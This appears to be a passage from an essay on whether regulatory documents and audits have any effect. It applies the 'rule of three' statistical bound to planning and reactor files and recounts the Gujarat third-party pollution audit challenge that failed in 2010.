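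Such a search can prove more when there are more files. When something has never happened in *n* cases, a common rule of thumb is that its highest plausible rate is about 3 in *n*. A council that finds no effect in 3,000 loft conversions can be fairly sure that the document makes a difference in fewer than one case in 1,000. If a regulator finds no effect in 30 reactor applications, the true rate could still be one in ten. The search would also miss any deterrent effect. A council could test for that by waiving the document for a random half of applications and later visiting both groups of sites.

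Industrial plants in Gujarat similarly asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the board did not follow up on the reports. They were largely right about the board, and its files might have supported them, but they lost in 2010. By then the experiment was under way, and the same kind of report was beginning to affect how much the dirtiest plants polluted, because they had not chosen the auditor who wrote it and someone might return to take measurements.
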